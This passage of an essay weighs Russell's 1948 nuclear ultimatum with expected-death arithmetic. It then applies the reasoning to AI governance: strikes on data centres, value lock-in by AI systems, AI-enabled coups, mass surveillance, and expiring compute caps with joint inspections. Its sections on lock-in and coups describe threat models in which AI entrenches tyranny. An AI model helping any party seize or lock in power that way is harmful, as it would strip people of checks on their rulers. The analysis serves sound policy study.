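Lackey finds a utilitarian argument behind Russell's ultimatum. The argument is that if the Soviet Union got the bomb, a war between two nuclear powers would probably follow, and that a small one-sided war before then would do less harm. This depends on the deadline, because if the West could have made the same threat just as safely in 1960, it could have waited to see how dangerous the world became. Russell thought the threat would be less safe by then, so he had to act on a guess about the danger.

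A simple comparison shows how much depended on that guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ultimatum has a 50 percent chance of bringing lasting control. If it fails, it starts a war that kills 50 million people and brings no control. Without control, there is a chance *p* of a later nuclear war that kills 500 million. The expected death toll is 500*p* million from waiting and 25 + 250*p* million from the ultimatum, because half the time the ultimatum causes the early war and leaves the later danger in place. The ultimatum is better only if *p* is above 10 percent.

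| Yearly risk of nuclear war without control | Chance of war within 50 years | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from an ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 24 million | 37 million |
| 0.2 percent | 10 percent | 48 million | 49 million |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 197 million | 124 million |
| 4.5 percent | 90 percent | 450 million | 250 million |

The ultimatum looks like the humane choice if the annual risk was 4.5 percent, roughly what Russell's forecast for 2000 implied, but at 0.1 percent it would have killed more people than it saved. Nobody in 1948 had the evidence to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

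The assumptions about the early war matter just as much. Suppose, roughly as Russell hoped, that four ultimatums in five would succeed, and that refusal would lead to a war that killed 5 million people and brought control anyway. The ultimatum would then be better whenever *p* was above 0.2 percent. If only one in five would succeed, and the war would kill 100 million and bring no control, *p* would have to be above 80 percent.

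Lackey's evidence suggests that the gloomier version was nearer the truth. The United States had at most fifty atomic bombs in 1948, and a 1949 report concluded that even a hundred, accurately placed, could not stop the Red Army from moving west. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, no American bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks an attack would have massacred Russian civilians and left Soviet troops occupying Western Europe. The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known it, but he could have recognised that he didn't know. When someone at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he replied that people who knew had told him so.

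Even winning a preventive war might not have produced control. NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, rejected such a war partly because it would be difficult to create a satisfactory international order afterwards.

The comparison also leaves out the West's other options. The *Cavalcade* article itself suggested an American-led alliance to protect countries that agreed not to make atomic bombs, which Perkins regards as an anticipation of NATO. Albert Einstein wanted to start a world government without the Soviet Union and let it join later. Any policy that made a later war less likely would have weakened the case for an ultimatum.

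Mistakes about *p* are more dangerous when any one government can act alone. Suppose five governments each have a 10 percent chance of overestimating a danger badly enough to attack. If each decides for itself, the chance that at least one attacks is 41 percent. If three of the five have to agree, the chance of an attack falls below 1 percent. This helps explain the appeal of the argument in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) that preventive force could be justified if governments decided on it through an appropriate institution. But the calculation assumes that the governments make their mistakes independently, and allies who share the same faulty intelligence do not. Voting also takes time, which people who believe the window is short think governments lack.

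The same reasoning has appeared in discussions of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, by attacking its data centres if necessary, and think fear of this could deter such attempts. With AI, people disagree even more about the chance of catastrophe than they did in 1948. A government as worried as Christiano might see an attack on a data centre as self-defence, while the government that owned it, if as calm about AI as Narayanan and Kapoor, would see the start of a war.

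### Could people undo a tyranny?

Control could also do lasting harm without a war, if those with the power to enforce it refused to give up that power. Russell answers this worry most generally in the chapter "Liberty or Death?" of *Has Man a Future?*, where he argues against people who would rather see humanity end than live under Communism. He thought that people had eventually reformed or swept away the dreadful tyrannies of the past and could do so again if humanity survived. In 1945 he had taken nearly the opposite view, preferring atomic war to worldwide rule by a government as evil as the Nazis.

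In "Why World Government is Disliked", Russell compares nations to individuals. A law against murder takes away one freedom but leaves everyone except murderers freer, and he thought a ban on war would do the same for states. But a law against murder makes people freer only if the police obey it too. Trainer (2005), in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short*, points out that Russell warned in 1938 that police forces tend to acquire power of their own if nobody checks them. Russell proposed a constitution that would give the world authority only the powers needed to prevent war, and would bar it from interfering in religion, politics and economic systems.

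Russell admitted that the authority might still be oppressive for a time. In an essay that Trainer quotes, he says that people took 5,000 years to get from the despotism of the Pharaohs to the American Constitution, and might need another 5,000, or about 200 generations, to get from a bad world government to a good one.

Russell also wrote that the more tense the Cold War became, the more people would excuse crimes against liberty as a defence of liberty. This counts against founding such an authority in a hurry, because governments that set up controls in a panic are likely to give their officials wide powers and to treat objections as disloyalty.

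Recent work on lock-in challenges his belief that tyrannies end. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when a leader died, or when their people could see that foreigners lived better. People in a world state would have no foreigners to compare themselves with. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI systems could preserve a set of values exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Such systems would not age, and they could keep backup copies to correct any drift.

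A tyranny with a 2 percent chance of ending each year will last 50 years on average, and one with a 0.01 percent chance will last 10,000. Russell's examples support something like the 50-year figure, and he was right that on such a timescale tyranny is better than extinction. The lock-in argument makes the 10,000-year figure possible, but it depends on AI that nobody has built and on rulers who could keep control of it. It also does not show that a treaty would be the most likely route to tyranny, since whoever won an AI race might use the same methods.

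### Watching everyone

Russell's authority would mostly have had to watch governments, because only governments could build atomic bombs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if individuals could do comparable damage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and at least some people would want to cause destruction.

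Bostrom's remedies include much better global governance, and policing good enough to stop almost anyone from using a black-ball technology. Such policing would require watching nearly everyone, and the continuously recording tags that worried Buterin come from this paper. Suppose that anyone could make a city-destroying weapon at home, and that one person in a million would use it. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 attackers. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight, and even at 99.99 percent, at least one attack would be more likely than not.

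Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He also accepts that the surveillance meant to guard against one might itself produce a lasting tyranny. His argument gives a reason to want strong control if such a technology appears, but only a weak reason to build a surveillance state beforehand.

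Late control could be more oppressive than early control. As long as only large data centres can train a dangerous AI model, inspectors can visit those and leave everyone else alone. If better methods let people train one on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to check those computers. Someone who cares mainly about liberty might therefore support a limited agreement now to avoid a much more intrusive one later. This works only if the early agreement slows the spread of the dangerous methods, because otherwise people end up with both agreements.

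### Who would hold the power over AI?

Centralised control of AI might concentrate power more than any earlier arrangement. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI that did their work could remove this check. Russell's plan to mix nationalities in the world army would achieve nothing if the army consisted of machines loyal to one commander.

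Yet power would not be widely spread without central control. A few companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and if AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could become a decisive one. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider whether the leading Western efforts to build AI that matches people at most tasks should merge. They find the question very unclear but tentatively guess that a merger would be bad, because several projects can check one another.

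A halt and a merger concentrate different kinds of power. Inspectors who can only switch chips off cannot use them to train a superintelligence, so the worst they can do openly is deny AI to people who would benefit from it. The larger danger is that a government helps enforce the halt while secretly training its own model, because it would then have none of the competitors it would face in a race. A halt is therefore safer than a merger if the enforcers are open to inspection, and may be more dangerous if they are not.

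### Limits on the controllers

Several designs could make control less dangerous, though each gives up some protection. The simplest is a limit that expires unless the parties renew it. Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap for five years at a time, and each renewal has an 80 percent chance. The cap would need three renewals to last twenty years, which gives it about a 51 percent chance (0.8³). Expiry would allow a bad rule to end without a revolution, but a good rule might also lapse during a trade dispute, and companies could prepare large training runs to start as soon as it did. Expiry also offers no protection if the controlling authority can renew its own mandate.

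Buterin's chips would need regular permission to keep working, so a deadlock would halt AI. With an expiring cap, a deadlock would instead let the cap lapse, and AI would no longer be restricted by it. The choice between them depends partly on whether one fears the technology more than the people controlling it.

Applied to AI, Russell's preference for narrow powers would mean a rule that covered only very large training runs and ignored how people used existing models. Such a rule would leave fraud, surveillance and most military uses of AI to other laws. It would also be hard to keep narrow. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to a third each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years, even if chips get no faster. Inspectors would have to watch far more places to prevent the same thing. The parties could stop officials from quietly widening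 their own powers by requiring a new agreement before each extension, but the danger might spread faster than they could negotiate.

Rivals could also share the inspections. American and Chinese inspectors might visit each data centre together and report separately to their own governments, so that neither side could invent or hide a violation without the other knowing. The inspectors would have no power to punish anyone, so the system would lack the swift and certain punishment that Baruch wanted. But a government could correct a violation without giving in to a public threat, which Kennan thought essential in dealing with Moscow. Companies would lose some secrecy, and either government could still stop the inspections by refusing entry.

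Governments could avoid most of these drawbacks by preparing without a halt. They would register chips, test monitoring equipment and agree on procedures while companies went on training models. They would lose little if the danger proved small, but otherwise they would lose time. If the preparations take three years and the chance of passing the point of no return is 2 percent a year, the total risk is about 6 percent. At 20 percent a year it is 49 percent, and a government that believed the higher figure would want to halt first and prepare afterwards. As with Russell's ultimatum, the decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, but preparing too cautiously would not itself kill anyone in the meantime.

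Preparation also has a political risk. Bostrom warns that a surveillance system kept in reserve is dangerous even if the people who build it never intend to switch it on, because their successors might. Equipment that could read every computation on every chip would be much more useful to a tyrant than a register of large chip clusters, so governments that want to keep their options open would do better to start with the register.
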